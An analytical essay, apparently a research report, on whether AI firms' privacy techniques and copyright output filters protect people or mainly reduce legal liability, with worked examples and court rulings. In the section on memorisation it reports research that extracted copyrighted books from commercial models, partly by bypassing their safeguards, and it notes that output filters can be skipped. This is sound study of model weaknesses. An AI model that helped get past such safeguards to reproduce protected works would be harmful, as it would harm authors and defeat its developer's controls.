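These cases are good evidence that a privacy rule can hurt competitors, but weaker evidence that Apple designed its rule to do so. The French and Italian announcements include no estimate of how much Apple gained. Apple often takes a commission on what users pay for apps but generally receives no share of publishers' advertising revenue, so it could have gained if publishers had started charging users. However, a four-year study by Reinhold Kesler, as described by PPC Land, found that the rule raised the probability of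 an app charging an upfront price by only 0.071 percentage points. German data protection authorities also viewed the rule favourably, although they did not consider it legally necessary.

Apple's case is most like an AI developer's when the developer sets conditions for customers who also compete with it, as in the coding tool example. Apple could impose its rule directly because it controls which apps people can install on an iPhone, but no AI developer has that kind of control over its rivals' access to customers. To bind all its rivals, an AI developer has to persuade legislators, who hear from opponents and can add exemptions, as California's did.

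### Evidence that would separate safety from exclusion

Apple's case suggests asking whether a rule that hurt rivals less would protect people equally well. For AI, a government could require safety testing but provide it free to small developers. A large company that wanted safer models would have little reason to object, because its rivals would still have to pass the same tests. If it campaigned for compulsory testing but against public help with the cost, it would seem much more interested in burdening rivals than in making models safer.

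Whether a company is willing to follow the rules it sets for others is also evidence of its motives. A developer that requires security reviews of independent coding tools should be able to show that its own tool passes them. Motives are harder to judge when a company supports a law that requires only what it already does. Such a law costs the company very little and may cost its rivals a lot, but a company that sincerely believed in a precaution would also have adopted it early.

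After a law takes effect, researchers could compare accidents, prices and the number of new developers with those in places without the law. If developers closed or stayed out of the market, prices rose and accidents did not fall, the law would have protected large companies more than the public. Researchers could not tell from these results what the law's supporters had intended.

Proposals to reduce exemptions would be especially good evidence of a large company's motives. Suppose a large developer wanted to extend a safety rule to 200 small companies, at a cost of $5 million a year each. It should be able to explain how the rule would prevent at least $1 billion of harm a year. If the small companies' models were too weak to cause more than $10 million of harm, keeping out rivals would be a more plausible motive than safety.

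## Whether privacy techniques protect people or mainly move data outside the law

Apple's tracking prompt limited what other companies could do with people's data. AI companies also apply privacy techniques to data they want to use themselves, which can allow uses that were previously illegal, unpopular or too risky. For example, a hospital that can't send patients' scans to a developer might let the developer improve its model by training it on the hospital's own computers, where the scans stay.

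Patients may care about what a company does with their scans as well as who can see them. Most privacy techniques only limit who can see the data. Data protection law also restricts what companies do with it, by requiring them to have a lawful reason for using it and to tell people how they use it. A technique that took the scans outside the law's scope could therefore leave patients with less protection overall, even if it worked perfectly.

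### Encryption and private set intersection

How much encryption protects users depends on who holds the key. In 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the video-call company Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption, which only the people on a call can undo, while keeping keys that could have given it access to customers' meetings. Zoom settled the case, but if the accusation was right, its advertising was clearly privacy washing.

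Cloud companies also sell encryption to foreign governments and businesses as a way to keep control of their data. Yew and Judge point out that American law could still require the cloud companies to hand the data over. A customer that keeps the only key faces little risk from this, since the cloud company could hand over only encrypted files.

Encryption can lighten a company's legal duties too. Many American states don't require a company to tell customers about a theft if the thieves took only encrypted data and not the key. That seems sensible, because the thieves can't read what they took. An exemption is harder to justify for a company that keeps using the encrypted data itself. Yew and Judge quote one definition of personally identifiable information that covers only "unencrypted electronic information". That wording would help such a company argue that privacy law no longer applies.

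Private set intersection uses scrambled data to let two companies find out how many customers they have in common without showing each other their lists. Suppose an advertising company knows that Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev saw an advertisement online, and a card company knows that Ben, Dev and Eve later bought the product in a shop. The companies can learn that two people did both.

Both companies turn each person's email address into a number using the same public rule. Each company also picks a secret key, which is 3 for the advertising company and 5 for the card company. To scramble a number, a company raises it to the power of its key, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. Ben's number is 3, so the advertising company gets 3³ = 27, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 23.

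| Person | Number | Advertising company's key only | Card company's key only | Both keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 8 | | 16 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 13 | 12 |
| Cleo | 4 | 18 | | 3 |
| Dev | 6 | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Eve | 8 | | 16 | 2 |

The companies then take these steps:

1. The advertising company scrambles its four numbers and sends them to the card company.
2. The card company scrambles them again with its own key, shuffles them and sends them back.
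3. The card company scrambles its own three numbers and sends them over.
4. The advertising company scrambles those three again and compares the two lists.

The order of the keys makes no difference to the result, so anyone on both lists ends up with the same final number. Here 12 and 8 appear on both, and the advertising company learns that two of its four viewers bought the product. Because of the shuffle, it can't tell which two. (Anyone could crack numbers this small by trying every key. Real systems use enormous ones.)

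A more elaborate version also adds up what the matching customers spent. If Ben spent $40 and Dev $60, the advertising company learns only the total of $100. But it could run the calculation again without Ben, get $60 and work out that he spent $40. Requiring a minimum group size or adding a little random noise would make this harder.

In 2018, Bloomberg reported on an arrangement between Google and Mastercard that let Google check whether online advertisements led to purchases in shops. The arrangement used private set intersection. According to Yew and Judge, Google said its "double-blind encryption" stopped it and its partners from seeing each other's identifiable records. Mastercard said at the time that it provided no individual transactions.

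Yew and Judge argue that the deal gave Google more detailed data about its users, but they also write that the companies shared only the minimum needed to confirm that advertisements had worked. Both claims could be true only if Google learned which of its users had bought something. In the example, the shuffle prevents the advertising company from adding Ben's purchase to his profile. Mastercard's statement suggests that Google received only totals, which would make the arrangement much less intrusive.

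Whether the technique protected people also depends on what the companies would have done without it. It protected people if the companies would otherwise have swapped customers' names, but it created a new way to monitor shopping if they would have shared nothing. The second possibility seems more likely to merit concern here because, as Yew and Judge note, the encryption also protected each company's valuable data from the other, which a plain swap would not have done. In either case, the technique did not involve cardholders' consent.

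### Federated learning

Federated learning trains a model on data that stays on people's phones or in separate organisations. Take a phone keyboard that predicts the next word. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose its model is a single number, the probability that "you" follows "thank", which starts at 0.50. One training round goes like this:

1. The company's server sends the model to three phones, which hold 100, 300 and 600 examples of their owners' typing.
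2. Each phone adjusts the model to fit its own examples. The results are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40.
3. The phones send back only the changes: +0.10, 0 and −0.10.
4. The server averages the changes, giving more weight to phones with more examples. The average is −0.05, so the new model is 0.45.

The server then repeats the process with other phones. The company never receives what anyone typed, so a thief who broke into its server wouldn't find a collection of private messages.

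#### What the updates reveal

The changes can still reveal the data behind them. Suppose a hospital helps to train a model that predicts recovery time. The model multiplies a patient's age and drug dose by two weights, then adds a constant. After comparing the model's prediction with one patient's record, the hospital sends back a change of 104 for the age weight, 60 for the dose weight and 2 for the constant. In this model, the change for each weight equals the change for the constant multiplied by the patient's age or dose. Anyone who sees the changes can divide the first two by 2 and learn that the patient is 52 years old and took a dose of 30.

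Data can sometimes be recovered from a large model's update, though this is harder than with a small one. In 2019 Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han reconstructed images and sentences from this kind of update. In 2024 Ivo Petrov and colleagues attacked language models and recovered whole batches of text, up to 128 passages at a time. Such attacks generally work best when the attacker sees one participant's update on its own, and they get harder when each phone trains for many steps before sending its update.

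Secure aggregation hides the individual updates. One phone might add 7 to its change while another subtracts 7, which makes each number look meaningless but keeps the total correct. This works well if the company follows its own procedure. However, Liam Fowl and colleagues showed in 2021 that a dishonest server can send out an altered model whose updates contain copies of users' data, and some of those copies can remain intact in the total.

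Federated learning protects people from thieves and casual snooping, but users still have to trust the company that runs it. Adding noise to the updates reduces how much they have to trust the company. Google reported in 2023 that it had done this for all the neural next-word models in its Gboard keyboard.

#### The argument that nobody collected the data

Yew and Judge suspect that companies like federated learning because many privacy laws apply to organisations that collect, hold or process data. If the data never leaves a user's phone, the company can argue that it did none of these things. They quote Shadmy and Ligett, who say a "central incentive" for the technique is the chance to build models from data that is legally or ethically difficult to collect.

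The argument that a company isn't responsible for data it can't access looks weak in the EU. The EU's top court ruled in 2018 that the Jehovah's Witnesses community shared responsibility for notes its members took while preaching door to door, even if the community had no access to them, because it organised and encouraged the preaching. A company that designs a keyboard, its model and the training process has at least as much control. The argument may be stronger under laws whose duties depend on collecting data.

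Google made a related argument in 2021, when the EU was consulting on its draft AI Act. Article 10 of the draft set requirements for the datasets used to develop high-risk systems, and Article 64 gave authorities access to those datasets. According to Yew and Judge, Google wanted the law to prioritize privacy-enhancing technologies, and said these technologies would make it difficult to "demonstrate compliance with dataset requirements" or to give authorities direct access.

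In the keyboard example, Google would have been right about access, since the server holds no dataset. But an authority could still check the data's quality. If it worried that the keyboard worked badly for Polish speakers, it could ask Google to have each phone count its Polish examples and report the count with some noise added. Checking for mislabelled medical scans would be harder, though each hospital could let an inspector examine a sample on site.

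The final Act contains no explicit exemption for these techniques, so Google may not have gotten everything it wanted. Yew and Judge cite another researcher, Hooker, who warns that companies could also spread training across many places to stay below legal limits on computing power. Yew and Judge don't show that any company has used federated learning to avoid those limits or to hide copyrighted sources.

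### Differential privacy

Federated learning controls where the data sits during training, but the finished model can still memorise it. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result. A training method M satisfies it if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set of possible results S,

**Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ**

The left side is the probability that training on D produces a result in S. When δ is zero and ε is small, adding or removing one record hardly changes that probability, so the model can't reveal much about that record. An ε of 0.1 allows a change of about 11%, while an ε of 2 allows a factor of 7.4. A nonzero δ permits a small additional difference, and developers try to keep δ tiny.

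Suppose a snoop thinks there is a 1% chance that a developer trained a model on your medical letter. If the developer used differential privacy with an ε of 2 and a δ small enough to ignore, nothing the snoop finds in the model can justify raising that estimate above about 7%. A snoop who started at 50% could reach 88%.

Developers usually achieve this by capping how far each example can move the model at each training step, then adding random noise to the total. The noise doesn't have to grow with the number of examples, so using more examples per step reduces its effect, but this takes a lot of computing power.

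Google used this method for VaultGemma, a small language model with one billion parameters, released in 2025. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* that they used about 518,000 passages at each of 100,000 steps. The total is roughly 53 trillion tokens, about four times the size of the dataset.

#### What the guarantee covers

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee, with ε of at most 2 and δ of about one in nine billion, covers a single passage of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a whole document. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy separately. For seven copies together, ε rises to 14, which allows their inclusion to change the probability of a model output by a factor of about 1.2 million. The guarantee is similarly weak for someone whose private details appear on many web pages.

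The model did much better in practice than this worst case. Sinha and colleagues took about a million samples of its training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and checked its output for the next 50. They detected no memorisation, although every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorised something. This is good evidence that the model resists that kind of attack, though an attacker could try others.

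Some privacy guarantees cover even less data. The one in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) hides which of two chatbot answers a person preferred, but doesn't cover the question or the answers themselves, which might contain much more sensitive information.

A company can truthfully advertise differential privacy and still protect people very little. In 2017, Jun Tang and colleagues examined the system that collected usage data from Apple's Macs and found that its settings allowed a privacy loss (ε) of up to 16 per day. At that level, a person's data can change the probability of a given output by a factor of almost nine million. Apple had promoted its use of the technique without publishing that figure, and it disputed how the researchers added up losses across different types of data. Buyers could judge such claims more easily if every company stated its ε,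 its δ and what counts as one record.

#### What it costs in accuracy

VaultGemma performs far worse than Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of about the same size. Its performance is closer to that of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The table gives their scores out of 100.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
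| Choosing a sensible next sentence (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Differential privacy doesn't account for the whole gap, because Gemma 3 also benefited from newer data and training methods. Sinha and colleagues still describe private training as roughly five years behind.

Models trained with differential privacy also make more things up. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained an older model, GPT-J, on recent Wikipedia articles, asked it to write those articles and checked its claims. On articles about AI, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary training, 33.8% with an ε of 16 and 31.6% with a stricter ε of 8. The model had scored 32.9% before it saw the articles, so training at the stricter setting seems not to have made it more accurate. Privacy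 reduced accuracy less on science articles, by about 2.5 percentage points at both settings.

An ε of 8 is a weak guarantee in theory, since it allows a factor of nearly 3,000, but it still removed most of the benefit of the AI articles. Ramesh and colleagues found that private models made false statements rather than leaving out the facts they failed to learn. A standard measure of how well a model predicts text often failed to show the problem, so a developer that relied on it might sell a less truthful model without noticing.

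Differential privacy is unusually expensive for a company. It limits what the company can learn from each record, and it leads models to make more false statements, which could drive away customers or lead to lawsuits. A hospital that used it to protect the patients in its training data might give worse information to the patients it was treating.

### Confidential cloud processing

People also reveal private information when they use a finished model. A request usually travels to the cloud in encrypted form, but the server has to decrypt it before the model can answer, and at that point the company's staff could in principle read it. Confidential computing uses special hardware to seal off the part of the server where this happens. A phone typically uses it as follows:

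1. The server's hardware produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running.
2. The phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
3. If they match, the phone encrypts the request so that only that server can open it.
4. The server answers and deletes the request.

Apple introduced a service of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone. Meta announced Private Processing in 2025 so that WhatsApp could offer AI features, such as summaries of unread messages, without Meta reading the messages. Google followed with Private AI Compute later that year.

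Outsiders can verify some of what these companies promise. Apple publishes the software that runs on its servers, along with the source code for some security-critical parts, and lets researchers run the software on their own computers. A phone won't send a request to a server whose software isn't on the public list. Meta also committed to an outside record of its software's fingerprints. Google published a technical description and hired the security firm NCC Group to review its system.

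A matching fingerprint proves which program is running, but someone still has to check whether that program leaks data. An outside review helps, though it covers only the version reviewed. Users also have to trust the hardware, which usually sits in a building the cloud company owns. In October 2025, researchers extracted secret keys from recent Intel and AMD server chips with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machine, which is hard for outsiders to get, but the cloud company already has it.

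A company can reduce its legal burden by running an AI service that deletes customers' requests and never lets the company read them. It can't give the police requests it can't read and has already deleted, and a break-in is less likely to expose customers' data. But it also can't easily scan the requests for abuse. Under EU law, the company would still be processing personal data, because its own servers handle the requests for purposes it chose. At least in Europe, these services therefore seem to protect customers more than they reduce the company's legal burden.

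### When data counts as personal

Several of these legal arguments depend on what counts as personal data. The GDPR covers information about anyone a company or another person could identify by means they are reasonably likely to use. A company that removes names but keeps a key linking the records back to people has pseudonymised the data, and the law still applies to it. If nobody could reasonably identify anyone from the data, it is anonymous and the law doesn't apply.

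#### Models as personal data

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, decided in Opinion 28/2024 that regulators should judge separately whether each AI model is anonymous (EDPB, 2024). A developer can't establish that a model is anonymous just by arguing that it contains billions of numbers and no obvious list of people. The model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the chance of extracting their personal data from it, or of getting that data through ordinary questions, is "insignificant".

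The EDPB tells regulators to look at how the developer chose and filtered its data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted attacks. None of these is enough on its own. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered, and a model that anyone can download may need tougher testing than one that only a company's employees can use. If the developer can't document its precautions, a regulator may find that it has broken the law's accountability rules.

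This gives developers a legal reason to prefer techniques that work. Training a model only to refuse personal questions would do little to stop someone who downloaded it from extracting personal data. The case for VaultGemma would be much stronger, although its guarantee covers passages rather than the people the legal test concerns. Even a developer that met the test would still have to comply with the GDPR for the personal data it used in training.

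#### The same data in different hands

The EU's top court considered pseudonymised data in September 2025. After a Spanish bank failed in 2017, the EU's Single Resolution Board asked its former shareholders and creditors for comments. The board replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte might receive their comments.

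According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal* (2025), pseudonymised data isn't necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it. The case concerned pseudonymised comments that the EU's Single Resolution Board sent to Deloitte. If Deloitte had no realistic way to identify the commenters, the comments might not be personal data in its hands. But they were personal data for the board, which could identify the commenters and had to tell them who would receive their data before it sent anything.

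In the shopping example, the advertising company might use this reasoning to argue that the card company's scrambled numbers aren't personal data when the advertising company holds them. The card company couldn't make that argument about its own customers, and would have to tell them about the sharing. Scrambling data can therefore reduce the recipient's legal duties without removing those of the company that collected it.

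#### The proposed change to the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding three sentences to the GDPR's definition of personal data, according to Millendorf. The sentences would have stated that information isn't personal data for a company merely because someone else could identify the person. The change was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law.

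Supporters could say this only followed the court. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a pro-reform commentary, argues that regulators had stretched the GDPR into a "law of everything". The EU's data protection supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". A company might, for instance, keep its customers' names in one subsidiary and argue that the coded records in another weren't personal.

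The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the member states removed the new definition from a draft in February 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they kept the existing definition in the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October. They would instead add standards for pseudonymisation. A Council of the EU working paper proposed asking the EDPB to explain when pseudonymisation really prevents others from identifying someone. Members of the European Parliament had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Parliament still had no agreed position in late October, so the definition could still change.

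A different part of the member states' text may matter more to AI companies. The campaign group noyb says a new Article 88bis would generally let companies use personal data "in the context of AI" without consent, and calls this "digital expropriation". White describes the same part more mildly, as clarifying the lawful grounds for using personal data and the need for safeguards. People would keep a right to object in some cases.

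The Commission's proposed definition would have made pseudonymisation more valuable, because a company could have escaped some duties by pseudonymising the data it passed on. If noyb is right about the proposed Article 88bis, companies would have less need to escape such duties, and so one less reason to pay for any privacy technique.

### Which techniques companies choose

Companies seem to decide how they want to use data and then look for a technique that makes that use acceptable. Google used private set intersection to measure the effect of its advertisements, and federated learning to train models on what people typed, which would be alarming to collect. Meta used Private Processing to offer AI features in chats it had promised not to read.

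In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise advertisements in most countries. It used a strong privacy technique for WhatsApp messages, which it couldn't read anyway, but not for conversations it could use to sell advertising. Apple earns most of its money from devices and services, so it has less to lose by making itself unable to read requests.

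Differential privacy fits the same pattern. It protects people from a danger that the other techniques mostly don't address, but it reduces what a company can learn. Google has applied it to keyboard predictions and to a small model intended largely for research, while continuing to offer its ordinary Gemma models.

Google and Apple both passed over cheaper techniques that they could have defended, which is some evidence against the view that privacy techniques mainly move data outside the law. Google added noise to Gboard's updates, even though it could have claimed without the noise that it wasn't collecting people's typing. Apple could have run its AI on ordinary servers, as most of its competitors did, but it chose not to.

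Companies mostly appear to choose techniques that preserve valuable uses of data, and to accept stronger protection when they give up little by doing so. This doesn't show that they are mainly trying to avoid the law. A company worried only about its reputation would probably make many of the same choices, and a developer that rejects differential privacy may simply not want to sell a model that gets more facts wrong.

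A better test would compare several techniques on the same product. Researchers could train a keyboard model with federated learning alone, with federated learning and noise, and on data that volunteers agreed to share. They would measure each version's accuracy and cost, then attack all three in the same ways. Suppose federated learning alone predicted 20% of words correctly and exposed 200 out of 10,000 people, while adding noise lowered accuracy to 19.8% and the number of people exposed to 2. A company that knew this and refused to add the noise would place very little value on the privacy of the other 198 people.

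Researchers could test whether companies adopted privacy techniques because of the law by comparing their practices between countries or over time. Article 88bis might allow such a comparison if it becomes law. Companies that had adopted the techniques mainly to use Europeans' data legally could then weaken or drop them in Europe. Those that kept paying for them would probably have had another reason, such as keeping customers' trust.

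## Whether synthetic data and output filters reduce copying or mainly liability for it

AI companies face a similar choice under copyright law. A developer that wants its chatbot to write well could buy licences for good novels, but they cost money, and training on weaker text would make the chatbot write worse. It could instead train the chatbot on synthetic text from another model that was trained on the novels, or train on the novels themselves and block any answer that recites them. Both measures can reduce copying, and both give the developer a defence if a novelist sues.

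### How developers make synthetic data

Suppose a developer wants a small model to solve school physics problems. It might proceed like this:

1. It collects topics or real documents, such as textbook pages, to start from.
2. It asks a larger "teacher" model to write new exercises on those topics, or to put the pages into other words.
3. It discards wrong answers, duplicates and passages that are too close to the originals.
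4. It trains the small model on what remains, often mixed with real text.

Models that learn only from each other's output can get worse with each generation. Research cited by Yew and Judge suggests that adding synthetic data to real data, instead of replacing it, can improve a model. Developers therefore still have a reason to train on real works at some stage.

#### Whether invented records are personal data

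Synthetic data can also stand in for personal records. A hospital might fit a statistical model to 10,000 real patients' records, then use it to generate 10,000 invented ones. A company that buys the invented records can argue that it neither collected nor holds anyone's data. Yew and Judge quote a textbook on synthetic data, according to which "privacy regulations would not apply" and companies would need no further consent.

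The company's argument is overstated, at least for Europe. The hospital processes real patients' data when it trains the model, so the GDPR covers that step. A synthetic record can also match a real patient. If the hospital has treated only one 97-year-old with a certain rare disease, the model may reproduce her record almost exactly, and anyone who knows her could recognise it. Training the model with differential privacy would make this much less likely. The company's argument is stronger in the United States, where many privacy laws cover only particular industries and define identifying information narrowly.

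#### Whether anyone owns a model's output

A developer can argue that nobody owns what a model writes, so nobody can object on copyright grounds when another model trains on it. The US Copyright Office refuses to register works that have no human author, and a federal appeals court upheld that position in March 2025.

But a text with no copyright of its own can still contain someone else's protected work. If the teacher model's exercise repeats a page of a textbook, the publisher still owns that page. AI companies also restrict how others use their models' output. OpenAI's terms, for instance, forbid customers to use it to develop competing models.

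A better argument is that good paraphrases carry over only facts and ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. A small model trained on them has few of the textbook's sentences to memorise, so it will copy less. But the teacher model may have learned from the textbook without anyone paying its author, and the small model could replace the textbook just as effectively. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who left the developer Stability AI over its use of copyrighted work, calls this "copyright laundering".

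Adobe's image generator, Firefly, is the best-known example. Adobe promoted it as safe for businesses because it had learned mainly from Adobe's own library of stock pictures and from works whose copyright had expired. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that contributors had uploaded AI-generated pictures to that library, including some from a rival generator, Midjourney, and that Adobe had trained Firefly on some of them. Adobe put AI-generated pictures at about 5% of the training images. (Yew and Judge give a figure of up to 14%, which seems to be the share of AI pictures in the whole library.)

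Artists whose work had helped to train Midjourney could therefore have contributed to Firefly without agreeing to it or being paid. Nothing suggests that Adobe planned this as a way around copyright, and a small share of such pictures may hardly have changed what Firefly produces. But including them weakened Adobe's claim to know where its training data came from.

#### A court's view of rewritten training data

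An American appeals court has considered a similar chain, with people instead of a teacher model. ROSS Intelligence was building a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, which publishes short summaries of the points of law in judgments, called headnotes. ROSS paid a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from judgments. The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) writes for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that this was not fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

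Rewriting seems to have helped ROSS only where the new text differed enough from the original. The trial judge examined a batch of 2,830 headnotes and found copying beyond reasonable dispute for 2,243 of them, because the memo questions closely resembled the headnotes and differed from the judgments.

An output filter would not have helped ROSS at all. Its search engine showed users only passages from uncopyrighted judgments, never the headnotes.

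Writing for a rightsholders' group, Madigan (2026) sees the ruling as a warning to chatbot developers in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The ruling may not apply to chatbots, because ROSS's system generated no new text and ROSS meant it to replace Westlaw. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways.

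### How an output filter works

An output filter compares a model's answers with a store of protected texts, such as a poem that contains the line "the grey boat waits beside the broken pier tonight".

1. The developer cuts the poem into overlapping runs of four words, such as "the grey boat waits" and "grey boat waits beside", and stores a fingerprint of each. This line produces six.
2. As the model writes an answer, the filter looks up every new run of four words.
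3. Ordinary phrases often match by chance, so the filter acts only on several matches in a row. Suppose the limit is five, which corresponds to eight consecutive words.
4. When an answer reaches the limit, the filter cuts it off, replaces it with a summary or adds a link to the source.

An answer that repeats the whole line produces six matches in a row, so the filter blocks it. "The old boat waits beside the broken pier at dusk" produces only three and gets through. A lower limit would catch it, but would also block more answers that weren't copied. Real filters check longer stretches. GitHub's coding assistant, for example, has compared about 150 characters at a time with public code. Daphne Ippolito and colleagues showed in 2023 that even a filter that blocks every exact match lets near copies through.

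The filter acts only after the model has produced the words. The developer still has the training file, and the model could produce the poem again because its parameters haven't changed. The filter doesn't protect poets whose work isn't in the store. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter.

### How much commercial models have memorised

Output filters would matter less if models memorized little of their training text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover copyrighted books from four commercial models released in 2025. They counted only long, near-verbatim passages. The table shows how much of the first Harry Potter book they recovered.

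| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did they have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Harry Potter is an extreme case because so many copies and quotations of it are online. The low figure for GPT-4.1 doesn't show that it had memorised little, since it eventually refused to continue. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) tested three commercial models on 81 books and found that models can hold the text of books they refuse to recite.

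Developers can also reduce memorisation itself. Models mostly memorise passages that appear many times in their training data. Katherine Lee and colleagues found in 2021 that removing repeated passages made models reproduce memorised text about ten times less often, without making them less accurate. Differential privacy reduces memorisation further but costs much more. A developer that filters its model's answers without removing duplicates from the training data is missing a fairly cheap way to reduce copying.

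### Indemnities that depend on the filter

A business that publishes a chatbot's answer could be sued if the answer copies someone's work. Developers therefore offer copyright indemnities, which are promises to defend business customers in court and pay what those customers owe. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic announced indemnities between September and December 2023.

Microsoft's promise applied to commercial customers of its Copilot assistants who "used the guardrails and content filters we have built into our products". The company has asked more of customers who build their own products on its Azure service. They have to turn on detection of protected text, instruct the model not to infringe copyright, test for copied output and keep the test results.

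OpenAI's indemnity terms have excluded customers who "disabled, ignored, or did not use any relevant citation, filtering or safety features". Google's have a similar exclusion. In 2025, Anthropic's commercial terms had no such condition, but excluded uses that a customer knew or should have known would infringe someone's rights. These indemnities generally don't cover people who use a free chatbot.

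Under a condition like Microsoft's, the filter setting helps determine who pays for a lawsuit. Suppose a lawsuit would cost a customer $2 million, and turning the filter on lowers the chance of one from 0.2% to 0.1% but blocks useful answers worth $3,000. The table shows the customer's total expected cost in dollars.

| | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No indemnity | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Indemnity without conditions | 3,000 | 0 |
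| Indemnity only with the filter on | 3,000 | 4,000 |

The customer keeps the filter on only if the indemnity requires it. The developer then expects to pay $2,000, half of what it would expect to pay under an unconditional indemnity, and the chance of a lawsuit falls by half. In this example, the contract reduces copying as well as changing who pays for it. If the filter annoyed customers and caught little copying, the contract would change only who pays, because customers who turned the filter off would lose the indemnity and authors would be no worse off.

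An indemnity doesn't take away an author's right to sue, and a rich developer may be easier to collect from than a small customer. But authors get nothing from the indemnity if a developer trained on their books and their words never appear in an answer.

### What the courts have rewarded

Rightsholders had brought 138 copyright lawsuits against AI companies in the United States by late August 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026). The table covers the main US and European decisions, and the technical choices that would lower a developer's liability if other courts followed those decisions.

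| Case | Outcome | Choices it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, US, June 2025 | Training on books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated books was not | Buying books; filtering answers |
| *Kadrey v. Meta*, US, June 2025 | Training was fair use on the evidence these authors presented | Keeping long passages out of answers |
| *Getty v. Stability AI*, UK, November 2025 | The model was not itself an infringing copy | Training outside the UK; models that store no images |
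| *GEMA v. OpenAI*, Germany, November 2025 | Memorised lyrics infringed copyright, both in the model and in its answers | Licences; preventing memorisation |
| *GEMA v. Suno*, Germany, July 2026 | The same applied to songs, and training in the US also infringed | Licences; lawful access to recordings |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, US, September 2026 | Training a competing search engine on copied headnotes was not fair use | Uncopyrighted sources; thorough rewriting |
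| *Like Company v. Google*, EU, November 2026 (adviser's opinion) | Answers based on live news articles can infringe | Less copying in answers; respecting paywalls |

#### Germany and the copy inside the model

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. OpenAI relied on the copyright exception for text and data mining, which lets companies copy works to analyse them. The Munich court decided that memorising lyrics isn't analysis and leaves a copy in the model, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. The court also held OpenAI responsible for ChatGPT's answers, because a user doesn't take over liability by typing a simple request, as Thyagarajan reports in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*.

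Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that developers may need several measures to comply, such as filters, licences and retraining. OpenAI has appealed.

The same court went further against Suno, which sells an AI music generator. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the court ordered Suno to stop storing six songs in the model's parameters and to stop offering that model in Germany. Suno could not comply with either order by filtering the model's outputs, even if the filter worked perfectly.

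The German court compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards some of the sound but still contains the song, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The British judge in the Getty case had rejected the idea that a model contains copies of its training images. Measurements of memorisation partly support both courts. A model that can recite most of a novel holds something very like a copy of it, but models cannot recite most works this way.

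The German approach may unintentionally let AI companies use output filters to avoid liability. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the court tied infringement to models that reproduce works in response to fairly simple prompts. An effective filter keeps those copies from reaching listeners, but it also means a songwriter might never find out that the model had memorised a song.

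#### American courts and filtered answers

Filters have been more useful in the United States. In *Bartz*, the judge noted that Anthropic had placed filters between Claude and its users, and that the authors did not claim Claude had given anyone copies of their books. He indicated that the case would have been different if Claude's answers had infringed. But the filters did not protect Anthropic from claims over the pirated books it had downloaded, which it settled for $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 a book.

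In *Kadrey*, Meta benefited from evidence that Llama would produce no more than about 50 words of any of the plaintiffs' books. Memorisation varies so much between books that this is weak evidence about other works, such as the Harry Potter novel that one version of Llama had partly memorised. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, reads the judge as holding the view that training is usually not fair use, and attributes Meta's win to the plaintiffs' poor lawyering.

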